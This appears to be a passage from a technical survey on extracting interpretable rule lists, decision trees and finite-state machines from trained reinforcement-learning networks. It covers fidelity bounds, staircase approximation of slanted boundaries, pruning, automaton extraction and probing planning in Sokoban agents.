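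Coppens and colleagues first tried this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the top right corner and some mud near the middle. Ordinary CN2 divided the grid into several sectors. The adapted version needed only two rules, "go right until the last column" and "then go up", but an agent following them walks straight through the mud. A refinement step expanded them to seven rules, which gave optimal behavior.

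Their main test was one level of a Mario game, where the network saw the 10-by-10 block of squares around Mario and chose among six actions. They accepted any action whose probability was at least 90% of the most likely action's. This produced ten rules, seven of which chose "jump", and the list played badly because Mario also has to move right to finish the level. They then ran the network again, noted which rule applied where the network and the list disagreed, and relearned those rules with the disagreements added. Over 50 episodes, the refined list scored about as well as the network, but its rules are harder to read. The refined rule they print has seven conditions, up from two in the original.

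They suggest that the 90% threshold could also apply directly to action values, but this would be risky. In the key-and-door room, bumping into the door has 90% of the value of opening it, so it would count as acceptable, and the learner could produce student B again.

### Bounding the return that the rules lose

It would be useful to have a guarantee that turns a disagreement rate into a limit on lost return. Garrido-Merchán proves one for rule lists, similar to an earlier one for VIPER's trees:

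$$J(T) - J(S) \le \frac{2 R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$J(T)$ and $J(S)$ are the expected returns of the teacher and the student, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. $\varepsilon$ is the share of the teacher's visits in which the student disagrees, with visits discounted over time like rewards. Every return lies between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so one different action can lower the return by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the discounted number of steps where they could disagree.

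In practice, this bound is nearly useless. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 0.99$ and 5% disagreement, it limits the loss to 990, in an environment where no policy can earn more than 1. The measured loss was 0.0727. For the bound to guarantee a loss below 0.1, the student could disagree with the teacher on only about one visit in 200,000.

Garrido-Merchán's second bound replaces the worst possible cost of each disagreement with its actual cost:

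$$\left|J(T) - J(S)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s \in D} d(s)\,\left|A^{S}(s, a_T(s))\right|$$

Here $D$ is the set of states where the student and teacher disagree, $d(s)$ is the share of the teacher's discounted visits that fall in state $s$, and $a_T(s)$ is the teacher's action there. The advantage $A^{S}$ is how much the return would change if the student took the teacher's action once and then went back to its own policy.

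The two students from the key-and-door room, where $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, make the difference between the bounds visible:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on the teacher's route | 78% | 89% |
| Worst-case bound on the loss | 38 | 8.6 |
| Advantage-gap bound | 0 | 0.43 |
| Return actually lost | 0 | 0.43 |

Student A disagrees on the first two steps, which have a discounted share of $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19$, so its worst-case bound is $2 \times 0.19 / 0.01 = 38$. Student B disagrees only on the ninth step, which has a share of $0.1 \times 0.9^8 \approx 0.043$, so its bound is 8.6. The worst-case bound is therefore larger for student A, whose disagreements are harmless, than for student B, which earns nothing. The advantage-gap bound is right for both. For student A, the teacher's step up is as good as the student's step right, so the advantage is zero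 and so is the bound. For student B, opening the door once would earn 1 where the student's policy earns nothing, so the bound is $0.043 \times 1 / 0.1 = 0.43$.

The second bound equals the true gap when the disagreements all help or all hurt, but overstates it when some help and others hurt, because taking absolute values stops their effects from cancelling.

Computing the advantages exactly requires a list of every reachable state and the probability of every transition. Anyone who has those can compute both returns and subtract one from the other, so the bound adds no information about the size of the loss. It is useful mainly because it breaks the loss down by state, which helps in deciding which rules to edit.

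### An environment small enough to check completely

Garrido-Merchán tested the bounds on KeyDoor, a two-room version of the key-and-door task in which the goal lies behind the door. The agent has six actions: four moves, picking up the key, and opening the door. Reaching the goal earns 1, and every step costs 0.01. KeyDoor has only 16,944 reachable states, so the teacher can be queried in all of them, which makes DAgger unnecessary, and every return can be computed exactly by solving linear equations.

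He trained the teachers with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm whose networks output action probabilities. He trained the teacher until it had nearly converged in 15 runs and stopped early in another 15. The students copied the greedy version of each teacher, which always takes the most probable action.

With the converged teachers, the rule lists had six clauses, reached the goal every time and earned 0.8122, the highest return possible. They disagreed with the greedy teacher on about 5% of visits and outperformed it by 0.0727. The teacher's action was never better in the states where they disagreed, so the advantage-gap bound was exact. The rule lists probably did better because a few general clauses cannot reproduce the network's mistakes in isolated states.

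With the undertrained teachers, the lists copied many of the networks' mistakes. Their return averaged about 0.60, and in 10 of the 15 runs they did worse than the teacher did when it sampled from its probabilities. Garrido-Merchán then ran an automatic search that added, reordered or removed clauses and kept an edit only if it raised the exact return. After at most two edits per run, every list reached the goal every time. The paper's abstract wrongly claims that the edited programs achieve the optimal return in every run. The results section reports this for only 14 of the 15 undertrained runs, with the last one just short at 0.8108.

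The edits raised the return but slightly lowered fidelity, increasing disagreement with the greedy teacher from 29% to 32% of visits. This is the result to hope for when the teacher is bad.

In a smaller trial, Garrido-Merchán gave three of the faulty lists to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude found that the clause for walking to the key had an extra condition about the door, which left an agent without the key stranded beside the door. Four edits brought all three lists to the optimum, and the exact evaluation confirmed each one. The automatic search had tested between 57 and 98 candidates per list to reach the optimum. Three lists are not much evidence, but the trial illustrates what people hoped to gain from rules, because the fault was visible in the text of a clause.

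These results are due in large part to the vocabulary. The predicate for "the direction toward the key" runs a hand-written search for the shortest path around walls and locked doors, so the vocabulary already contained a large part of an optimal policy before any teacher was involved. If two edits can repair a bad list, it is worth testing how well the same search for edits does when it starts from an empty list with no teacher.

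### Shortfalls in larger tasks

The exact calculations work for up to perhaps 100,000 states. The view in the Mario game has 100 squares with 24 possible contents each, which makes too many states to list. The only option is to run the student many times and average the scores, which gives an estimate with error bars but no guarantee.

Fidelity is a poor substitute for running the rules in the environment. On CartPole, a list of nine clauses agreed with Garrido-Merchán's teacher on about 90% of held-out states but scored only about 210, while the teacher scored 490. The rules pushed the cart in the sensible direction, but their thresholds were too coarse, and small errors built up until the pole fell.

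Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, a paper on learning programs without a teacher, used VIPER as a comparison. They limited the trees to a depth of six and averaged over three runs:

| Task | Teacher (PPO) | VIPER's tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 |
| MountainCar | −98.6 | −97.1 |
| Acrobot | −62.6 | −67.8 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| LunarLander | 283 | 164 |

The tree did about as well as its teacher on the three simple control tasks and much worse on the other two. Its results on LunarLander also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 54. But copying a policy doesn't always reduce return on harder tasks. On one task with a simulated four-legged robot, the tree scored 329 and its teacher scored 174.

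The loss on DoorKey, a grid task much like KeyDoor, may come largely from the vocabulary. When Garrido-Merchán gave VIPER features such as whether the agent is facing the key, its trees scored 0.969 on the grid size they were trained on, about the same as the teacher's 0.966, and they also worked on other grid sizes. With the coordinates of the agent and the objects instead, the trees scored 0.505. This is another case of the error floor from missing predicates, which more rounds of DAgger would not remove.

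LunarLander is harder to explain this way, because its eight numbers already describe the lander's position and motion. Garrido-Merchán's lists also fell short of the teacher there, which he attributes to the fine control a soft landing requires. Rules that compare one number at a time with a threshold can only approximate a slanted boundary between two actions with a series of steps.

### When the best small policy does not resemble the teacher

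Some loss can remain even with the right predicates and a perfect fit. Suppose an agent can reach a goal in ten steps across a river, where each stepping stone requires a different move, or in fourteen steps along a straight road. The teacher takes the stones and earns $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. A student limited to two rules cannot represent ten different moves, so even its closest copy of the teacher falls into the water and earns nothing. "Walk to the road, then follow it" needs only two rules and earns $0.9^{13} \approx 0.25$, but it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, so an algorithm that rewards agreement won't find it. DAgger doesn't help, because if the student wanders onto the road, the teacher's labels lead it back to the stones.

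*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) calls this the imitation gap and points out that a small student may use up its few branches copying decisions that aren't needed for a high reward. The DoorKey result partly fits this explanation. Hu and colleagues trained a program without a teacher, under the same depth limit as VIPER's trees, and it scored 0.95, so a compact policy that does well must exist. However, each condition in that program can combine several features, while a condition in VIPER's trees tests only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

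The alternative is to ignore the teacher and search for the small tree with the highest return. Vos and Verwer write the environment and the tree as a single optimization problem and run a solver on it. According to Xiong and colleagues, this was feasible for roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states, and in some of the larger environments, such as tic-tac-toe, the solver needed hours to outperform VIPER. SPOT breaks the problem into smaller ones by alternating between computing the value of each state under the current tree and finding the best tree given those values. For a tiger chasing a randomly moving antelope on a five-by-five grid, it found a tree with eight leaves that covers all 625 states. One of the tree's rules has the tiger wait when the antelope is near the left wall.

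Direct search can get stuck on a bad tree. On the firewire benchmark, which has 4,093 states, SPOT had a normalized return of −0.01 after an hour when it started from a random policy. It reached 0.64 when it started from a tree that Vos and Verwer's method had found in five minutes, even though that tree also scored −0.01. These methods also need the full list of states and transitions, as the advantage-gap bound does. For an environment like the Mario game, where no such list exists, copying a trained network and then testing the copy is still the more practical way to get a tree or a rule list.

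## How many rules a policy needs

The boundary where a network switches from one action to another is usually slanted or curved. Threshold rules can only approximate it in steps, like a staircase, so a closer match needs finer steps and usually more rules.

### A slanted line and a staircase

Suppose a network balances a pole on a cart. Its inputs are the pole's tilt and angular speed, each scaled from 0 to 1, and it pushes the cart right whenever the two add up to more than 1. If you draw a square with tilt on the horizontal axis and angular speed on the vertical axis, the boundary between pushing right and pushing left is the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right. The network pushes right above the diagonal and left below it.

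Now cut each side of the square into ten equal intervals, which gives 100 cells. Rules built from these thresholds have to treat all the states in a cell alike. The diagonal runs through ten of the cells and cuts each one in half, so the rules get half of each of those cells wrong whichever action they choose. If the states are spread evenly over the square, the rules must disagree with the network on at least 5% of them. Five clauses and a default are enough to reach that minimum:

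1. If tilt is at least 0.9, push right.
2. If tilt is at least 0.7 and speed at least 0.2, push right.
3. If tilt is at least 0.5 and speed at least 0.4, push right.
4. If tilt is at least 0.3 and speed at least 0.6, push right.
5. If tilt is at least 0.1 and speed at least 0.8, push right.
6. Otherwise, push left.

With 20 intervals per side, ten clauses of this kind would reduce the disagreement to 2.5%. The policy is simple enough that "tilt + speed > 1" describes it completely, but a language that can't add two features needs many clauses to approximate it.

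### How the staircase grows with more features

Garrido-Merchán extends this to $d$ features, each cut into $B$ intervals. He proves that the best threshold list disagrees with the network on at most a fraction $C/B$ of the states, for some constant $C$, provided that the states don't bunch up too much and the boundary isn't infinitely crinkled. For a straight slanted boundary and evenly spread states, the disagreement is also at least $c/B$, for some smaller constant $c$, so no threshold list can improve faster than $1/B$. The number of cells that the boundary crosses grows like $B^{d-1}$.

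The second result explains the first. If you fix the intervals of all features but one, you get a column of $B$ cells, and there are $B^{d-1}$ such columns. A slanted boundary passes through a large fraction of the columns and crosses only a few cells in each. Each cell holds $1/B^d$ of the states, so the crossed cells together hold about $B^{d-1}/B^d = 1/B$ of them.

These are the numbers for $B = 10$, leaving out a constant factor that depends on the slant:

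| Features | Cells in total | Cells the boundary crosses | Growth in crossed cells when disagreement halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 2 times |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 8 times |
| 8 | 100 million | 10 million | 128 times |

The paper's abstract claims that a slanted boundary forces a list to have on the order of $B^{d-1}$ rules, but this is not true in general. The proof only counts cells, and one clause can cover any number of cells. Suppose the cart network receives eight features but its output still depends only on tilt and speed. The proof covers this case because it only requires that at least two features matter. The boundary now crosses ten million cells, but the same five clauses and default still reach the lowest possible disagreement.

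The number of rules can still become very large when every feature matters. Suppose the network adds up four features and pushes right when the sum exceeds 1.95. If every clause says "push right" and the default says "push left", the closest list with ten intervals per feature needs 670 clauses, because each clause can cover only one corner of the staircase-shaped boundary in four dimensions. A list that mixes the two actions might be shorter, and the proof doesn't give a minimum length for such a list. But the example does show that thresholds are poorly suited to decisions that weigh many features against each other.

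### Rule counts in practice

Garrido-Merchán also counted the clauses in the lists he extracted with DAgger, the procedure that adds the student's own states to the training data. He raised $B$ from 2 to 12 on three control tasks. The clause counts are approximate:

| Task | Features | Clauses at B = 2 | Clauses at B = 12 | Return at B = 12 | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 9 | 120 | 479.6 | 489.8 |
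| Acrobot | 6 | 12 | 85 | −84.7 | −84.3 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 20 | 300 | 155 | 221 |

If these counts had grown like $B^{d-1}$, they would have risen by factors of 216, about 7,800 and about 280,000, but they rose by factors of about 13, 7 and 15. Garrido-Merchán says that the counts are not a test of the growth law. The LunarLander list is also short partly because it copies the network poorly. At $B = 12$ it agreed with the network on only about 78% of held-out states, while the lists for the other two tasks were above 95% by $B = 8$.

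He attributes the shortfall on LunarLander partly to its eight features. That is plausible, but three tasks are too few to separate the effect of the number of features from everything else that makes a task hard, and Acrobot needed fewer clauses than CartPole despite having more features. Finer thresholds did not always help. On CartPole, a policy with about 34 clauses scored 473 at $B = 3$, but the score dipped at $B = 4$ because the thresholds happened to fall in bad places.

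Garrido-Merchán compared trees with lists on two tasks, and the trees did better on both. Averaged over all values of $B$, they outscored the lists by more than 75 points on CartPole and about 15 on Acrobot. They were ahead in all 15 runs on both tasks, although he labels the Acrobot result a match in his table. He attributes the difference to the list format, because a tree can share one test among many leaves. But any tree can be rewritten as a list with one clause per leaf, so the format can't be the whole explanation. His algorithm adds at most three conditions to a clause, which may matter more, since a deep leaf can depend on many conditions. The trees were also larger on average.

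Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied networks for ten tasks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Most of the trees scored about as well as the networks. The large losses were on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah, where the score fell from 8,898 to 5,023, and Walker2D, where it fell from 3,917 to 1,815. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is probably responsible. Another possible cause is that these robots need continuously varying forces, and a leaf can only give one fixed combination of them. The trees also seem to have been trained only on states that the networks visited, without the later rounds of DAgger, which could explain some of the loss.

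On LunarLander, the tree scored 233 and its teacher only 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher was overfitted and that the simpler copy generalized better. The teacher was also weak compared with Garrido-Merchán's, which scored 221. The tree's score still suggests that threshold rules can produce a good landing with eight features, but the tree may have hundreds of leaves, too many for a person to take in.

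### Slanted splits

A tree with oblique splits, which test weighted sums of features, needs only one split for the cart network. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) mentions a distillation method by Kohler and colleagues (2024) that uses oblique splits.

Slanted splits make each test harder to read. "Tilt plus speed is above 1" is still manageable, but a test such as "0.8 × height − 1.7 × sideways speed + 0.3 × angle > 0.2" mixes quantities with different units. A rise in one can cancel a fall in another, so a person can't point to the condition that decided the action. Good slanted splits also take more work to find. With eight features and ten intervals each, single-feature splits have only 72 thresholds to try, but the weights in a slanted split can be any numbers. And if the network's boundary curves, even slanted splits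 have to approximate it piece by piece.

Some slanted splits have an obvious meaning. In the Atari game Skiing, "the skier's horizontal position minus the flag's is below zero" is a slanted split on two coordinates, and it means the skier is left of the flag.

### Pruning a large tree

Instead of making each test more powerful, Ringer and Tokic removed tests that contributed little. One of their methods limits the depth of the tree and replaces everything below the limit with the most common action there. Another looks at how mixed the actions are at each node, using

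$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the node's training examples that have action $k$. A node with 95 examples of "left" and five of "right" scores 0.095. If the score is low enough, the node becomes a leaf.

Neither method uses the return to decide what to cut. Ringer and Tokic's third method does:

1. Run the policy and count how often it passes through each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
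3. Run the smaller tree and measure its reward.
4. If the reward has dropped too far, undo the removal, halve the batch and try each half separately.
5. Repeat until no more nodes can go.

After every cut, all three methods also merge neighboring leaves that have the same action, which changes nothing about the policy.

The reward check matters because a rarely visited node can be essential. In the key-and-door room, the agent uses the leaf for opening the door only once per attempt, so a method that removed nodes based on visits alone would remove that leaf early and reduce the return to zero.

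The third method did best on most tasks. On CartPole, it cut a tree from eight leaves to six without loss. On the version of LunarLander with continuous thrust, where the teacher scored 262, the tree with 1,024 leaves scored 236. A tree with 116 leaves scored 138, but one with 32 leaves scored 206. The standard deviations were between 91 and 164, so much of this variation could be chance. If the 32-leaf tree is chosen because it scored well, that score probably overstates how good it is, so retesting it on new attempts would be sensible. For anyone who has to read the tree, cutting it from 1,024 leaves to about 30 is still worth a modest loss in score.

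Pruning requires running the policy many times in a simulator. It also starts from a tree grown to copy the network, and the best small tree may be structured quite differently.

### Searching for the best small tree

Andriushchenko and colleagues search for that tree directly. In their introductory example, a robot crosses a maze in which every move has a 10% chance of taking it to the wrong neighboring cell. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average, and a tree must be four levels deep to represent it. The best two-level tree, which has at most three tests, takes 13.3 steps, a half-step increase that most people would accept for a smaller tree.

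Their tool, dtPAYNT, avoids checking every tree one by one:

1. Start with the set of all trees up to a given depth.
2. In each state, allow any action that at least one tree in the set would take, and compute the best policy under those limits. No tree in the set can do better than this policy.
3. If the policy is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the whole set.
4. Otherwise, ask a logic solver whether some tree in the set represents the policy exactly. If one does, it is the best tree in the set, so keep it.
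5. If none does, split the set in two and go back to step 2 with each half.

If the search finishes, the result is provably the best tree of that depth. The tool can also shrink an existing tree by replacing one branch at a time. On a network protocol model with 1.5 million states, it reduced a tree from 236 tests to 22 in half an hour and lost about 1% of the optimal performance. On another model, the same procedure only reduced the tree from 841 tests to 452.

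The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Most runs hit the 20-minute limit before the search finished, so the trees usually came without a proof of optimality. Results were weaker where a good tree needs more than eight levels. In one maze, the best tree reached 0.76 on a scale where random actions score 0 and the optimal policy scores 1. Like the other direct searches, the tool needs a full list of states and transitions.

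Some of the trees are small because of a convention about unavailable actions. If a leaf names an action that the agent can't take, the agent picks one of the available actions at random. In one model with a million states, a tree with no tests was optimal because of this convention. That is useful to know about the model, but a person reading the tree wouldn't know what the agent will do in the states where it chooses at random.

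The similar method from Xiong and colleagues gives less consistent results than their paper suggests. They searched for three-level trees on nine models, with an hour for each. Their method started from a tree that Vos and Verwer's solver had found in five minutes. It beat that solver's one-hour result on five models, tied on one and lost on three, although they write that it "consistently outperforms" the solver.

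### Rules about objects

The "left of the flag" example suggests another way to avoid the staircase, which is to give the rules a vocabulary of relations between objects. In the key-and-door room, the agent should step right when its column number is lower than the key's. On a plot of one column number against the other, that boundary is a diagonal. Threshold rules need four clauses for it in a room with five columns:

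- the agent's column is below 2 and the key's is at least 2
- the agent's column is below 3 and the key's is at least 3
- the agent's column is below 4 and the key's is at least 4
- the agent's column is below 5 and the key's is at least 5

A room with 16 columns needs 15 clauses, and the four clauses from the small room don't apply when the agent is in column 7 and the key is in column 9. The single clause "the key is to the right" covers every case in a room of any width.

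Variables save more clauses when there are several objects of the same kind. With six keys and four doors, propositional rules have to cover 24 pairs, while a first-order rule needs one clause.

Garrido-Merchán tested how well the two vocabularies carry over to new grid sizes. He trained 15 teachers on an 8×8 version of DoorKey, copied each one into five students on that grid, and ran them all on smaller and larger grids without further training. Two of the students were ordinary CART trees and two were VIPER trees. These are the average returns, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results:

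| Policy | Median size | 6×6 | 8×8 | 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | 12,038 parameters | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| First-order list | 9 clauses | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| CART tree, relations | 17 leaves | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER tree, relations | 14 leaves | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| CART tree, coordinates | 359 leaves | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| VIPER tree, coordinates | 387 leaves | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

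The coordinate trees failed completely on the new sizes. A test such as "the agent's column is at least 5" may separate the two rooms on one grid, but on a larger grid the wall can be in a different column, so the test no longer separates them. "The agent is facing the key" describes the same situation on any grid. The coordinate trees were not good on their original grid either, although the paper's introduction says they match the others there. With hundreds of leaves, they had apparently memorized many positions without capturing the underlying pattern.

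The trees that used relations transferred as well as the first-order list, so the relational vocabulary explains the transfer, not the clauses or variables. The teacher network transferred too, so this test gives no reason to prefer rules to the network for generalization. Fidelity would have been a poor guide to transfer here, since the first-order list agreed with its teacher on about 91% of held-out states and the relational trees on about 99%, but they did about equally well on the new grids.

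The nine clauses also rely on the same kind of hand-written path search as the lists for KeyDoor. This search handles much of the task but isn't counted in the nine, which matters when comparing them with the 387 leaves. Using the search is still worthwhile if people trust it, because they only have to check it once and can reuse it for the key, the door and the goal.

First-order rules depend on reliable object detectors, and they can also be ambiguous because a clause can match several objects at once. Garrido-Merchán's programs use the first match in a fixed order. With a rule to pick up any key that fits the door, such a program would therefore choose whichever suitable key it lists first, even though that order isn't part of the clause.

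First-order rules help little when the input contains no separate objects. CartPole's four numbers describe one cart and one pole, so a variable has no other objects to refer to. A first-order list then becomes an ordinary list of thresholds and needs just as many steps to approximate a slanted boundary. Defining "tilt plus speed" as a new predicate could remove most of the clauses, but the predicate would itself be a slanted split, and its meaning would have to be clear enough for people to use it.

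## Policies that depend on memory or planning

The trees and rule lists described so far choose an action from the current observation alone, so they cannot copy a network that relies on earlier observations. Recurrent networks keep information about earlier observations in a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step.

### A color seen ten steps ago

Suppose an agent sees a red or blue light, each equally likely, and then walks ten steps down a corridor to a junction. It earns a reward for turning left after red or right after blue. At the junction, the light is out of sight and everything looks the same in both cases. A recurrent network can keep the color in its hidden state and always turn correctly. A rule that tests only the current observation can't distinguish the two cases, so it earns the reward at most half the time.

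The problem barely shows in the fidelity score, because the rule matches the network on all ten forward steps and on half of the turns, or about 95% of decisions. Missing predicates again set a floor on the error, but here no predicate that tests only the current observation can lower it.

Giving the rule learner the last eleven observations would solve this task, but not the same task in a corridor one step longer. A finite-state machine can handle any length with four modes: "walk, red seen", "walk, blue seen", "turn left" and "turn right". The machine enters the walking mode for the light's color, then switches to the corresponding turn at the junction.

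### Rounding the hidden state

A hidden state rarely takes exactly the same values twice, so a trained network has no ready-made list of modes. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, create one by rounding:

1. Run the trained network and record its hidden states and the features it computes from each observation.
2. Train two autoencoders, which are networks that squeeze their input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. Each unit in that layer can only output −1, 0 or 1. One autoencoder handles hidden states and the other handles observations.
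3. Insert both into the network, so that its memory and its input pass through these codes. If the score drops, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Run it again and record every transition: the old memory code, the observation code, the new memory code and the action.
5. Treat each memory code as a mode, and merge modes that lead to the same actions whatever the agent observes next.

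A middle layer of 64 units allows about $3 \times 10^{30}$ memory codes, but the Atari agents never used more than about 2,600.

Koul and colleagues first tested their method on tasks for which they knew the correct machine. One of these, Tracker, requires both memory and observations, as the corridor does. The method recovered the correct ten-mode machine in three of four runs. In the fourth, the rounded network was 98% accurate, and this small copying error left 50 modes after merging.

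They then extracted machines from six Atari agents, using four combinations of code sizes for each:

| Game | Network's score | Modes before merging | Modes after merging | Observation symbols after merging | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Bowling | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 | 60 |
| Boxing | 100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 | 97–100 |
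| Breakout | 773 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 | 1,040–1,430 |

"Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks" extracts finite-state machines from the policies of six Atari agents. In Pong, each observation leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so the paper concludes that the policy needs no memory. In Freeway and Bowling, the machine has a single observation symbol, which means it ignores the screen. The Freeway agent always moves up. The Bowling agent plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop, which is hard to notice just by watching it play. The paper concludes that the other three agents use both memory and observations.

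The loss in Breakout occurred because the machine never pressed "fire", which the player must do to continue after clearing the first board. This situation was rare, so the autoencoders were trained on too few examples of it to reconstruct it well.

### Learning a machine from queries

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, refine the rounding during extraction instead of choosing how fine it should be in advance. Their networks read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. The L\* algorithm learns a machine from two types of query: whether the network accepts a given string, and whether a proposed machine is equivalent to the network. Running the network answers the first, but no practical method answers the second exactly, so they compare the proposed machine with a rough one made by dividing the space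 of hidden states into regions. When the two machines disagree about a string, running the network on it shows which is wrong. If the proposed machine is wrong, L\* uses the string as a counterexample and builds a larger machine. Otherwise the division is too coarse, and they split one region in two.

On random languages that need ten modes, this method usually produced machines with ten or eleven modes within 30 seconds. An older method, which split the range of each hidden-state dimension in half, often produced machines with more than 60,000 modes.

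The counterexamples also revealed errors in the networks. One network correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses, yet it accepted the invalid address "25.net". Weiss and colleagues could not extract a useful machine from this network. After about three minutes, L\* produced one with 134 modes whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. Their method works well when the network has learned something simple, but they can't know beforehand whether it has. The method also requires a finite alphabet, so an agent that sees images would still need its observations rounded.

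### Small machines that mislead

Later work has mostly built on the rounding method. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapts it to extract finite-state controllers for tasks where the agent sees only part of the state. In a survey of papers up to 2024, Saulières lists nine works that copy a network into some kind of graph, including the one by Koul and colleagues.

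*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) is the most important follow-up for anyone who wants to read these machines. It found that merging puts very different situations into the same mode. Merging preserves only the actions, so a mode need not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

They therefore started from the unmerged machine and simplified only the diagram, for example by drawing a long sequence without branches as one arrow. This leaves the decision points, the modes where the next mode depends on the observation. A Bowling machine with 630 modes had only five decision points. They then removed branches one at a time, sent the machine down the most common branch instead, and kept the change if the machine still scored well.

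In all seven Atari games studied, removing every decision point left a fixed sequence of moves that ignores the screen but scores no lower. In Pong, the original agent had chosen between two loops of moves at the start of each round, though either would have won the point. The choice reflected a very slight difference in where the ball starts in odd and even rounds. A map of the pixels that influenced the choice highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which could be mistaken for evidence of strategy.

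Merging can be very misleading, as it was in one Boxing example. Before merging, the machine had 1,274 modes and no decision points, so it was a fixed sequence. After merging, it had 19 modes and 109 observation symbols, and every mode was a decision point. Someone reading the merged machine would wrongly conclude that the agent constantly reacts to its opponent.

The likely explanation is that these versions of the games are deterministic, so the same moves always produce the same screens. A mode in a fixed sequence has only one recorded observation, and the merging algorithm can fill in the missing transitions arbitrarily. Modes then rarely conflict, so the algorithm can combine hundreds of them and use the screen to track the agent's place in the sequence. This probably also explains why Pong seemed to need no memory. A machine that reacts to each screen and one that only counts steps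 can both score 21, so the score doesn't show which is closer to the network.

The pruned sequences prove only that the observations were unnecessary for the score in that exact game. The network might still respond to those observations if the ball started somewhere new. When Danesh and colleagues made the Atari games random, different attempts passed through mostly different modes, and no readable machine emerged. Pruning was also ineffective on LunarLander, where it left 184 and 230 decision points in two machines with more than 1,300 modes each. On the simpler CartPole, it left two decision points, with a perfect score.

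### Networks that plan

A finite-state machine suits a network that remembers a few facts, but some recurrent networks seem to use their hidden state to plan. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network for such tasks. Its best version has three layers that run three times before each move. It has no built-in model of the game, but it solves more levels if it processes the opening board several times before moving. Six of these passes raised its success rate by 4.7%. A rule based only on the present observation couldn't benefit from them, because it would give the same answer every time.

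In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan in the agent's hidden state. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict whether a box would later leave each square and in which direction. The probes predicted this far better from the hidden state than from the board. Over five thinking steps, the plan they decoded came closer to what the agent later did.

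A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the hidden state. In 200 hand-made levels, the agent could push a box to its target by a short or a long route and normally chose the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never pushed from here" along the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random patterns. Similar edits for the agent's own walking route worked 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns.

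In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the hidden state changed a box's direction as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted success in any of the three alternative directions and excluded moves that would obviously trap the box.

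The agent also sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step carries a penalty of 0.1. The decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The agent apparently paces to gain time for computation. A rule learner would treat the pacing as a response to the board and add clauses to reproduce it, although a student without a hidden state gains nothing from the delay.

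### Whether the network searches

Bush and colleagues thought the plans formed like a search running forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value, because they found no sign of a value attached to each plan.

A closer look at the weights brings these views nearer to each other. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan is visible without probes. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, and 59 of them store future moves. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from that square. These channels are much easier to read than the neurons in the small control networks that Wang and colleagues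 studied. The planning works roughly like this:

1. Mark the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes and targets.
2. Extend each path by a few squares, straight ahead if possible and otherwise around a corner.
3. Where a path hits an obstacle, write a negative value there and spread it back along the path, which erases the dead end.
4. Where two directions compete for the same box, let the stronger suppress the weaker.
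5. Repeat, and read the next move from the surviving paths.

The network selects among competing paths, but a path's strength doesn't measure its length. The network usually picks the shorter path because that path connects the box and target sooner.

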